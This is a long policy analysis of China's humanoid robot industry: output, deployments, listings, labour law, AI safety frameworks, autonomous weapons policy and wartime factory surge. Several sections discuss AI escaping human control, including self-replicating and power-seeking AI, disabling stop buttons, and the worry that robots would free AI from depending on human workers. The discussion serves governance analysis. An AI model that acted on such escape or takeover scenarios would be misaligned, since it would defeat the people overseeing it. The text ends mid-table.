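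State Grid had neither published the plan nor issued a formal tender when Robot Today described it in *State Grid's $938M Robot Mega-Order Signals China's Industrial AI Shift*. The article traces all the detailed figures to the one report by Li's outlet, Jiemian, so the many later stories about the "order" add little confirmation. Robot Today expected the main tender in the third quarter of 2026.

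Although it is still only a plan, State Grid's proposal bears directly on AI's dependence on people for physical work. Timothy B. Lee gave repairing overhead power lines as an example of work that few if any robots could do. State Grid now proposes to buy 500 humanoids for this kind of work, and as a state monopoly it can keep paying through several years of disappointing results that would put off a private buyer. If the robots succeed, power line repair will no longer be one of the clearer examples of a job that AI needs people to do. The company wants fewer accidents and faster repairs, and its reasons have nothing to do with AI.

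### How many humanoids China makes

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that companies made roughly 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Output had doubled about every six months since 2022. Denain and Rivière distrust the trend because it starts from a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted the machines for research or marketing.

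Chinese output has since risen faster than that trend. Wei Wei, an MIIT official, said in October 2026 that China had produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots by the end of June and that the ministry expected more than 100,000 for the whole year (Zhang 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). Doubling every six months would have given about 64,000 worldwide.

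It is unclear whether Wei's 40,000 covers the first half of 2026 or every humanoid China has ever made. If it covers the half-year, factories need to make 60,000 more by December. If it is a running total, they made perhaps 25,000 in the first half and need to make about 75,000 in the second. Xinhua's *China's embodied AI enters critical phase for large-scale application* (2026) supports the half-year reading, citing an industry report that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, 97% of the world total.

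Shipment figures, however, count robots sent to customers or dealers, while production figures can also include robots sitting in a warehouse or working in the maker's own laboratory. In January, Unitree (2026), one of the largest makers, corrected inaccurate sales figures circulating online and said it had shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Agibot, a rival in Shanghai, reached a production figure of 15,000 humanoids in June 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). That is presumably its total since it was founded three years ago, and it doesn't show how many of the robots reached customers.

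If China's 97% share is roughly right, companies outside China shipped only about 1,200 humanoids in six months. A cap on humanoid numbers that excluded China would currently restrain almost no one.

### What the robots do

Neither Wei nor the industry report gave a number for humanoids in paid work, but the June programme gives a rough idea. Its goal is about 10,000 robots, a tenth of the output MIIT expects for the year, and officials would be unlikely to set that goal if several times as many humanoids were already in paid work.

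Some humanoids do have regular jobs. Robotera, a Beijing company, has humanoids that pick up and turn over parcels on conveyor belts at more than ten logistics centres. Huanqiu's *开启中国机器人的“作业模式”* describes a humanoid in a Shenzhen electronics factory that lifts circuit boards from a conveyor and puts them into a testing machine. Both jobs involve one repeated movement at a fixed station, which is close to what an ordinary robot arm does.

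Other humanoids are closer to toys. Noetix's Bumi is 98 centimetres tall, chats with children and teaches them to dance and write programs. Noetix sold thousands in the four months after the launch in April 2026. Xinhua presents Bumi as evidence that humanoids have begun to enter homes, which is true, but it cannot do jobs such as repairing power lines. If official counts include such machines, a rise in the total is a poor measure of how much human work robots can take over. A cap on humanoids would have the same problem if it counted a Bumi the same as a robot that can do a worker's job.

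There is little public evidence that humanoids match people at ordinary work. The battery factory's figures of 15 seconds and 99% are targets, and State Grid's forecast that inspections will be five times as efficient also covers other kinds of robot. In May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics said humanoids in real production were limited to demonstrations and pilot projects. It argued that industrial robots, with fewer joints and simpler controls, will remain faster and more reliable at repetitive precision work. The federation represents the makers of industrial robots, but Huanqiu, writing in support of the government's programme, also concedes that although Chinese companies can build humanoids, the robots are still a long way from being able to work.

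### Which targets China has met

China met its 2025 targets for making robots. Its companies produced humanoids in batches, and Huanqiu counted more than 140 makers that had released over 330 models and shipped 84.7% of the world's total that year. Unitree and Agibot can reasonably claim global influence, although MIIT never defined the term. China also has more than enough clusters to meet the target, since at least ten provinces and cities now take part in the deployment programme. The supply of core parts is less secure, and Huanqiu reports that some Chinese joint motors still perform worse than the best foreign ones.

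The "brain" has fallen furthest short of what MIIT wanted. The ministry's account of the June programme lists weaknesses in AI models, hardware, adaptation to real workplaces and data. A Guizhou official told China Electronics News that China had about 500,000 hours of usable data from real physical tasks, and that commercial use would require tens of millions. Local governments have responded by building training sites, but *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, found that many of these duplicate one another and produce limited data.

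It is hard to say how much of the growth MIIT caused. Denain and Rivière observe that Chinese suppliers, assemblers and customers work in the same manufacturing clusters and so improve their products quickly. That advantage existed before the guidelines. The policy probably mattered more for demand, because state firms with instructions to find uses for humanoids had a reason to buy them in 2025, when private warehouses had little reason to.

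Humanoids are unlikely to become an important engine of growth by 2027. The Chinese Institute of Electronics expects a market of 870 billion yuan in 2030, less than 1% of China's present GDP. Even the government's main planning agency has warned of a bubble, as Bloomberg reported in *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). If all 100,000 humanoids expected in 2026 were put to work in factories, there would be about one for every 1,000 people in Chinese manufacturing. The federation interprets the Five-Year Plan as forecasting that humanoids will become commercial only toward 2030.

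Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, told the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that the turning point will come when a robot can do about 80% of tasks in almost any unfamiliar place. People would still have to do the hardest fifth of the work, which may include many of the repairs that AI depends on. But such a robot would be worth buying without a subsidy, and China would already have the factories to make it.

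## What slows the spread of robots inside China?

Chinese manufacturers expect to make about ten times as many humanoids in 2026 as officials aim to put to work by the end of that year. The gap exists partly because too few customers would pay for a robot's work and partly because of the robots' own limitations. The government also worries about unemployment, although it has so far done more to soften the effects of automation than to stop it.

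### Too many companies, too few customers

On 27 November 2025, Li Chao, spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, said the country had more than 150 humanoid robot companies. Over half were start-ups or had come from other industries, China Daily reported. Li thought this was good for innovation, but she warned of a surge of very similar products that would leave less room for research. A company that sells the same robot as its rivals has to compete on price, which leaves it less money for better hands or software. Goldman Sachs had recently warned that production was growing without actual orders, according to AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025).

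Li repeated the warning on 28 August 2026, when she told local governments not to rush into robotics just because others had. The NDRC wants less duplicated investment, but it also wants more robots at work, and at the same press conference Li promised the industry more help. The NDRC would build a system for collecting data from real robots, plan more training sites and connect robot makers with suppliers and customers, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026) reports that it would also encourage companies to open their workplaces for trials.

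Beijing Daily (2026), the capital's Party newspaper, complained that some places had built industrial parks before they had an industry to put in them. It said others wanted to assemble complete robots but avoided the difficult core technology. It compared this with the rushes into electric cars, lithium batteries and solar panels, which led to overcapacity and squeezed profits.

If the comparison holds, a bust may not slow the spread of robots. Overinvestment in those three industries hurt many companies, but it also made their products cheap, and China became the world's largest producer of all of them. A shake-out among humanoid makers could likewise leave fewer companies selling more robots at lower prices.

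Unitree's accounts show little sign of a price war. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, rose from about 44% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Global Times' *What's behind robotics firm's stock halving from its debut peak* (2026). In the first half of 2026, revenue grew by 49%, but profit excluding one-off items fell by 19%, to 244 million yuan, because Unitree spent more on research and marketing, according to City News Service's *Unitree Starts Shanghai Trading With a Bang*. Smaller companies may be doing worse, since few humanoid makers are profitable.

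### Unitree's fall and the freeze on listings

Unitree sold shares at 150.80 yuan each and listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026. The price reached 1,100 yuan that day and fell to 513.93 yuan within weeks. It swung this much partly because investors could trade only 7.44% of the shares at first, according to Global Times' *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (2026), so a burst of demand moved the price a long way.

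The 53% fall in Unitree's share price erased about 237 billion yuan of market value, but the company kept the 6.1 billion yuan it had raised. Its shares were still worth more than three times the offer price. The fall mainly hurt people who had bought near the peak and other robot companies that hoped to list.

China's securities regulator responded with "window guidance", or informal instructions to banks and investment firms. The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality*, a Reuters report from September 2026, cites one source who said humanoid listings had effectively been frozen and another who described only a slowdown. At least half a dozen companies were preparing to list. According to an earlier report in The Information, candidates now have to show they can earn recurring revenue and are on course to reduce their losses or achieve real innovation.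 Reuters relayed that report in *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree's volatile debut* (2026) but could not verify it.

The regulators are particularly concerned about revenue that depends on local governments. Some companies earn a lot from joint ventures and from centres that collect training data, where local governments may provide 80 to 90% of the initial investment. One of Reuters' sources estimated that some companies' valuations would fall by 60 to 70% without the revenue from these centres. Mint's *Chinese Regulators Seek Higher Bar for Humanoid-Robotics Listings* reports that Unitree said less than 10% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from industrial uses such as manufacturing and power grids. Public money therefore supports many purchases that ordinary customers would not yet make.

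### Jobs and the courts

The State Council, China's cabinet, made avoiding mass unemployment the "bottom line" of its five-year employment plan in June 2026. Young people have the most trouble finding work. Urban unemployment among non-students aged 16 to 24 was 18% in September, up from 17.7% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國9月青年失業率回落至18% 仍較去年同期高* (2026). The rate for people aged 30 to 59 was 3.9%, unchanged from a year earlier.

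These numbers don't clearly show that robots are putting factory workers out of a job. 聯合新聞網's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026) reports that rural migrants, who do much of China's factory work, had an unemployment rate of 4.8% in October, below the national rate of 5.1%. Some losses may be hidden, because migrants who return to their villages drop out of the urban survey. A factory can also automate without dismissing anyone if it stops hiring, which would hurt young people first. But 12.7 million students were due to graduate in 2026, which would strain the job market even without robots.

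Chinese courts and arbitrators have made it harder to dismiss people because of AI. The best-known case concerns a man surnamed Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for a technology company in Hangzhou and earned 25,000 yuan a month. When AI took over his work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and it dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou won at arbitration, then in a district court, and then in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case on 28 April 2026.

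Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* explains that China's Labor Contract Law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances" that makes the contract impossible to carry out. The court held that this phrase covers events such as a relocation or a merger, but not Zhou's replacement by AI. It also found the pay cut unreasonable. An arbitration panel had reached a similar conclusion about a map data collector, in a case that Beijing's labour authorities released on 26 December 2025. The panel considered the switch to AI a business choice, not an uncontrollable event, according to KIOS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026).

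Both men lost office work to software, but the reasoning should also cover a welder replaced by a robot arm, since buying the arm is a business choice too. The employer could still buy the arm, but dismissing the welder would be more expensive. The extra cost is modest compared with years of wages. The company's offer to Zhou was worth about twelve and a half months of his pay. Twice that amount would equal 25 months of pay, after which the company would save his whole salary, less the cost of the AI. Employers can avoid this expense by moving people to comparable jobs or waiting for them to retire.

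### The State Council's plan for AI and jobs

In October 2026 the State Council's General Office issued 18 measures on AI and employment. The measures encourage companies that adopt AI on a large scale to create an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers and help them retrain or find other jobs. Officials are to assess the risk to employment from some projects in sectors where companies need permission to enter the market. Officials are also to be cautious about the scale, intensity and pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries, according to *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026).

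Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, considers this an important change. According to a China Daily report relayed by Elbalad (2026), an Egyptian news site, she said that China used to let technology advance and leave the job market to adjust, but would now coordinate the two from the start. She may be right, but the measures are weak so far. TecnoAndroid's *Cina e IA* notes that they impose no national limit on layoffs and no general ban on automation, and only ask companies to observe the buffer period. It is also unclear whether a bad assessment could delay a project.

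However, the Chinese State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) encourages faster adoption of AI in virtually every industry until 2035. Ageing adds to the pressure to automate, because China's working-age population has been shrinking for more than a decade. TecnoAndroid's *Cina, la corsa ai robot umanoidi rischia di trasformarsi in una bolla* describes humanoids as a strategic answer to the loss of workers.

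China can have a shrinking workforce and high youth unemployment at the same time. Graduates who can't find office jobs don't necessarily want to work on an assembly line, so a surplus of them does little to help a factory that is short of welders. The October measures address this mismatch by prioritizing AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers.

That priority makes sense as employment policy, but it works against the argument from physical dependence. It would send robots first to dangerous work such as repairing live power lines, and protect jobs in sewing clothes, which employs far more people. AI systems still need people to repair power lines, but they could run for a long time without new clothes. A government that wanted to preserve AI's dependence on people would keep robots away from power lines, chip plants and mines for as long as it could.

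### Unreliable hands, uneven robots and scarce data

Humanoid makers describe problems that subsidies cannot fix immediately. At a meeting on industry standards in Beijing, executives named manufacturing consistency as a key challenge (ECNS, 2026). Gao Jiyang, founder of robot maker Galaxea, said that large AI models can amplify even subtle mechanical differences between robots. Engineers then have to calibrate each machine so that its sensors, joints and software work together.

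Small differences in joint angle can make a robot too inaccurate for some factory work. If a robot's arm is 60 centimetres long and its shoulder is one degree off, its hand will be about one centimetre from where the software expects it to be. The battery factory job in the government's deployment programme allows an error of half a millimetre, so the shoulder would have to be accurate to about one-twentieth of a degree. Cameras and touch sensors can correct some of the error as the hand approaches its target, but that takes time and adds parts that can fail.

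Hands and powerful joints are also expensive, because companies do not yet make them in large and steady enough quantities to bring the cost down. This is partly because customers are waiting for cheaper robots while suppliers are waiting for larger orders. State purchases can end the wait, as long as the hands work well enough for buyers to order again.

The data shortage may take longer to resolve, since one official estimates that China has only a small fraction of the data that commercial use requires. Wang Zhongyuan, director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told the same meeting that companies record and label their data in different ways. One company often can't use another's recordings, so developers repeat each other's work. The NDRC has promised a data system and common standards to fix this.

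Chinese experts disagree about how long these limits will last. Wang Xingxing of Unitree thinks that in two to three years the industry could build a robot that copes with most tasks in an unfamiliar place, which he sees as the turning point. Pan Helin, who sits on an MIIT expert committee, says a real boom could come next year or in a decade. He told Global Times, in *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026), that humanoids struggle to outperform industrial robots in factories and robot vacuum cleaners in homes. Wang Bing, who runs a humanoid robot incubator in Shanghai, says ten years is an optimistic estimate for robots in households, according to The Business Times' *'How many will survive?'* (2026).

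Wang Xingxing sells robots, so he has a reason to be hopeful, but the incubator also depends on the industry's success. How quickly each limit could be lifted may matter more. Companies have to build and install better hands one robot at a time, whereas better software could quickly improve robots already in service.

### Could Beijing use these limits to slow robots?

None of this is an effort to guard against the dangers of advanced AI. The securities regulator is protecting investors, the NDRC wants to prevent waste, and the State Council is trying to keep people in work. The government is paying to overcome the technical limits.

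Beijing could nevertheless use some of the same tools if it decided to slow the spread of humanoids. Its strongest tool is money. It could tell state companies to postpone purchases, stop local governments from funding data centres, and keep new companies off the stock market. None of these steps would need a new law, and the regulator can act quickly. Reports of its guidance on listings appeared three weeks after Unitree's debut.

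General warnings work less well. The NDRC cautioned against blind investment in new industries in August 2025, and warned about robots specifically that November and again in August 2026. Xataka's *China lleva años apostando por la IA y los humanoides* (2026) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on 9 October 2026 with another warning about blind investment. The same guidelines call for wider use of AI in humanoid robots. Local officials have good reason to think Beijing still wants them to build the industry, so slowing them down would require changing what earns them money and promotion.

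Cutting off money would also slow the spread of ordinary industrial robots much less. Factories buy these robots to save labour or improve quality, and would keep buying many without a subsidy. To slow those purchases, Beijing would need something like a permit or a tax. The new employment assessments could develop into a permit system if officials gained the power to reject projects, but at present the assessments cover the risk to jobs and not what a robot can do.

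Other countries would find it hard to rely on even a deliberate slowdown by these means, because window guidance involves no published rules and the regulator could quietly withdraw the guidance.

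## What do Chinese officials and experts say about the dangers of autonomous and embodied AI?

Chinese leaders and official advisers now warn openly that people could lose control of AI, and China has begun to plan safety standards for humanoids. But no official with power over the robot industry appears to have proposed slowing it because of this risk. These officials want robots to become safer as their use spreads. Some Chinese scientists, speaking only for themselves, give much starker warnings, mostly about AI models.

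Laws and ministry regulations bind companies. Technical standards are usually voluntary, but the state can make them compulsory. Frameworks and speeches aren't binding, but they show what worries officials and sometimes lead to rules. Expert opinions matter most when officials have asked for them.

### What the law requires

China's binding rules on AI have mainly been about politically sensitive content, and less about privacy, discrimination and jobs, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. China recently added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the clause created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety.

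In July 2026 China introduced three further measures, on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. The lawyer Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, describes them as a move from broad principles to detailed rules. Reuters' *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human-like interaction* (2025) reports that the draft on human-like AI applied to services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Such a rule might cover a talking robot for children, such as Noetix's Bumi, but probably not a humanoid that repairs power lines and has no personality.

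The measure on agents may become more important for robots, because software that plans and carries out tasks by itself can also direct a machine. Still, none of these measures appears to cap the number of humanoids or ban any particular physical ability.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is not binding, is the fullest official Chinese discussion of losing control of AI. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI, released it on 15 September 2025. One of them, the standards committee TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Leading laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to the framework.

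Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, that the framework's drafters did not rule out a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. They thought AI might then start "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power", and compete with humanity for control. This passage doesn't mention robots, and an AI could copy itself onto existing computers without any. But an AI that depended on humans for physical work could not keep copying itself indefinitely, so this dependence is an obstacle to the outcome the drafters feared.

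The framework's main remedy is human control. An appendix of principles recommends a control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and the framework suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These might stop a robot that has started to behave dangerously, if someone notices in time and the AI hasn't disabled the control. They would not keep people necessary, because China could fit every robot with a stop button and still replace all the workers who maintain the power grid.

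Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and companies, which makes it better evidence of official thinking than a document written for diplomats. The first version came out in September 2024. Four months later, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content are already in force. Ten days after version 2.0 was released, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risk.

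SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five levels of risk, which depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The framework's drafters want each industry's regulators to adapt the scheme, and this is probably the most likely way for the framework to lead to a real limit on robots. A large fleet of humanoids that ran on general-purpose AI and worked on the power grid would presumably score high on all three factors. A regulator could then demand more testing before the fleet grew, or reserve certain jobs for people. But the scheme would also let regulators approve most robots quickly, and the drafters' reliance on standards suggests they hope to avoid heavy regulation.

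Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that TC260 had published version 3.0 that month, and that the regulator itself had flagged the danger of losing control. The concern has therefore persisted through a year of very fast growth in both AI and humanoid robots.

### Guidelines and standards for humanoids

The World AI Conference's *Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance* is the document that deals most directly with controlling humanoids, but it carries little legal weight. A legal forum at the conference, which Shanghai hosts every July, issued it in 2024. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024) reports its official release. Under Article 30, the guidelines apply only to signatories, who follow them voluntarily. The first five signatories, none of them a robot maker, were Shanghai's law society, a humanoid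 innovation centre, an industry association, a standards committee and a court research base.

Article 19 would be demanding if it were law. A humanoid would have to follow preset rules and could not change its task or method without authorisation. But much of the value of a general-purpose robot comes from changing its method, such as deciding to move one box to reach another behind it. On a strict reading, the robot would have to ask someone first, which would slow it down and keep a person involved. On a looser reading, the owner could authorise any sensible method at the start, and the rule would change almost nothing.

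Under Article 22, developers should build in a way to interrupt a robot remotely when its user can't control it. That would help if the user had lost control or was committing a crime. But anyone who hacked the developer could also use it to reach every robot the developer had sold, the danger Vermeer and colleagues at RAND warned about.

Other articles call for safety certification before sale, regular inspections in use and a published report on the safety of humanoids worldwide. Compulsory certification could delay a dangerous model. Yet seven of the guidelines' articles cover developing the industry and six cover managing risk, and Articles 10 and 12 urge governments, companies and universities to invest more in humanoids. The guidelines evidently treat controlling the robots as compatible with having many more of them.

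The standards system of 28 February 2026 has more official backing. A committee under MIIT wrote it, and *New rules for robots* (Lan, 2026) calls it China's first national standard system for humanoids and embodied AI. It sets out the standards the industry needs in six areas, which ECNS lists as basic standards, computing, bodies and parts, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder and a vice-chair of the committee, listed safety standards among the immediate priorities, along with common task definitions and evaluation methods. He argued that robots can't do real work without industry-wide standards.

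He is probably right, so safety standards are more likely to speed the spread of humanoids than to slow it. A factory manager who knows a robot has passed a recognised test can buy it with less fear of accidents or lawsuits. Standards can also raise costs and delay weak products, which might drive out some of China's smaller makers, but the survivors would have a larger market. MIIT's 2023 guidelines on humanoids treated safety in the same way.

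Shanghai's priorities are similar. The municipal government's 2025 plan for embodied AI contains 24 measures, one of which deals with safety and ethics. The city promises a system for assessing risk, so that robots stay within safety limits and act in line with human values, but the plan provides no money for this work. A company that leads the writing of a standard can get up to 1 million yuan, and one that sells or leases robots can get up to 5 million.

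China also wants to shape the rules abroad. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, work began on global guidelines for embodied AI in industry, covering autonomous planning, groups of robots that work together, functional safety and ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). The guidelines are meant to help manufacturers upgrade their factories, but they might one day also give governments shared terms for defining a limit on robots.

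### What leaders mean by control

Official calls for human control over AI began before the recent boom. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry asked developers to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the committee's document as soft law from a single ministry that didn't necessarily reflect the leadership's views. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, spoke about keeping AI under human control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

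In July 2026, President Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time and referred explicitly to "loss of control" (失控). Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion hosted by Stanford University, consider this reference new. Chinese policy had long asked for AI to be "controllable" (可控), but that word can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. A statement by Xi matters more than any framework because officials throughout the system have to take account of it, but it still has to become a rule before it changes what robot makers do.

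It is also unclear what officials would try to prevent. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of losing control of AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a machine failing to follow its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage the machine. A humanoid that swings its arm into a worker is out of control in the first sense. People could lose control in the second sense even if robots never malfunctioned, for instance if robots ran the power grid for so long that nobody else knew how. The argument for slowing robots is about this second problem, whereas better joints, software and stop buttons mostly address the first.

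At the conference where Xi spoke, officials promised to use AI more widely in industry, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, had already described how wider use and safety fit together in its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The report compares China's AI policy to a flywheel, in which innovation leads to use and use leads to more innovation, and calls for a "safety core" to keep the wheel turning safely. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk, in both its statements and its actions.

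### Autonomous weapons

China has proposed banning one form of embodied AI, but defines it so narrowly that the ban would prohibit very little. The proposal concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. At United Nations talks in 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a July 2022 working paper for the same talks, China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones.

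The paper lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. It is lethal, it operates without human intervention or control for its whole task, and nobody can stop it once it has started. It also kills regardless of conditions or target, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that extend its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon has to meet all five conditions to be banned, which is the natural reading, an army could avoid the ban by adding a way to recall the weapon. A drone that found and attacked tanks by itself would be acceptable if its operators could call it back. It would also be acceptable if it attacked only tanks, because its effects would not be indiscriminate. Few commanders would want an indiscriminate weapon they couldn't stop, so China would give up almost nothing of military value.

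The paper allows acceptable weapons to be highly autonomous, provided that the weapons comply with the laws of war and people can suspend them at any time. China's civilian documents also allow a machine to do a great deal by itself if someone can interrupt it. Applying this principle to robots in general would permit any number of them.

### Experts who fear losing control

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is among the most outspoken Chinese experts on the dangers of AI. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, so it has a reason to collect encouraging examples. Zeng told the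 UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI might eventually drive humanity extinct, and that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them.

While AI needs human workers, that need is a practical reason of that kind. Zeng's concern is therefore close to the argument for slowing robots. But the pause he endorsed applied to training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, and would not have stopped anyone from building humanoid robots.

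The AI researcher Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, on AI in April 2025. That July, he warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI. Around the same time, Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus" at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They called for red lines that AI must not cross and for research into AI that is safe by design.

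Other senior scientists have joined similar efforts. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, sits on the steering committee of an international report on AI safety, alongside Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) states that all contributors speak as individuals. Zhou has argued since 2024 that AI's safety should improve at the same rate as its capabilities, along what he calls a 45-degree line. This is one of the few Chinese proposals that could lead to a slowdown, because it could justify a delay whenever safety fell behind. But it would need a measure of safety that everyone accepted, and Zhou developed the idea for AI models.

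In May 2026, Concordia AI found from its own tests that developers' safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its founder, Brian Tse, told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news outlet, that many experts at the 2026 conference feared threats were developing faster than society's defences.

### Experts on robots, and the sceptics

People who work on embodied AI tend to worry about more immediate dangers. In *具身智能安全：内涵及治理* (2025), the China Computer Federation reports on a meeting of about twenty specialists from universities and companies, including Unitree. Ji Xiaoyu of Zhejiang University explained how an attacker could use sound, light or electromagnetic signals to deceive a robot's sensors, making it misjudge its surroundings and move dangerously. He would rather build protection into the sensors than add it afterwards. Others pointed out that developers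 compress large AI models to fit them inside robots, and that nobody has properly studied how this affects safety.

Tian Chen of Nanjing University said that once AI can act physically, humans may no longer be the only dominant intelligence on Earth. Citing Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of AI, he warned of mass unemployment, extreme concentration of wealth and a possible threat to human survival. He proposed research on how intelligent machines and human society can coexist safely.

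The meeting's participants agreed that a robot out of control could do serious harm and that researchers should therefore start work on safety and testing soon. They also wanted designers to set clear limits on what a robot can do in a given task, much as RAND recommends. But they called embodied AI the most likely path to artificial general intelligence and said it was necessary for innovation. They recommended a safety framework, standards, more trained people, and Chinese-made versions of the key hardware and software.

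The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, so an expert can present the last recommendation, independence from foreign suppliers, as a way to make robots *anquan*. But someone who fears that robots will make AI self-sufficient might think a complete Chinese supply chain increases the danger.

A major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a 2025 report that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That ranking is reasonable if governments can act once the danger becomes clearer, but it is harder to justify for robots, because factories and fleets take years to build and would be costly to remove. State bodies are nonetheless beginning to look for warning signs. In February 2026, CAICT added tests for deception,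 self-awareness and loss of control to its benchmark for AI models, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports.

The Chinese government also suspects that other countries use safety to hold China back. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures, and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal to slow robotics as an attempt to obstruct China's development, especially while the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. A proposal from Chinese scientists would be harder to dismiss, but the best-known ones have focused on AI models.

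China's leaders might listen to experts who connected the danger of losing control of AI to robotics. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's control, which gives the leadership its own reason to take the danger seriously. To justify slowing robotics, someone would have to persuade the leadership that a stop button is not enough, and that the Party is safer while AI still depends on Chinese workers.

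## How does factory capacity turn into military power?

A government that accepted the case for slowing robotics would still have to think about its army. Factories help an army mainly by replacing the equipment it loses, so a country with more of them should be able to fight for longer. But a large civilian industry may take years to produce weapons in quantity, or may fail to produce them at all.

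### From a car plant to a weapon

When a war uses up weapons faster than expected, arms makers first add shifts. Once their machines run around the clock, the government has to build new plants or convert civilian ones. A car plant already has a building, power, machine tools and people who can run a production line. To make drones or armoured vehicles there, engineers have to replace the tooling, reprogram the robots, find suppliers of military parts and retrain the staff. The army tests the first weapons, and output climbs over several months as workers correct faults.

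Surge capacity is the ability to raise output quickly in a war or emergency. It depends on spare machines, stored materials and backup suppliers, which cost money in peacetime but earn little.

Fully converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, according to Denain and Rivière. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to switch its Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars. A new factory takes two years or more to build in most Western countries, but as little as 6 to 9 months in China. China could therefore build a new plant in about the time an American company needs to convert an old one.

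In a long war, the rate of replacement matters more than the number of weapons at the start. An army that starts with 10,000 drones, makes 1,000 a month and loses 3,000 a month will run out in five months. An opponent that starts with half as many but makes 3,000 a month can sustain the same losses indefinitely.

Wars can use up weapons much faster than peacetime factories make them. *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* (White, 2026) reports that after Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukrainian troops were firing about 8,000 American-supplied shells a day. American factories made about 14,000 a month at the time, enough for less than two days.

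### How fast output has grown in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière compared output growth before and after six sudden jumps in demand. Their figures are annual multipliers, so 2 means output doubles every year. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
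| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| World drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
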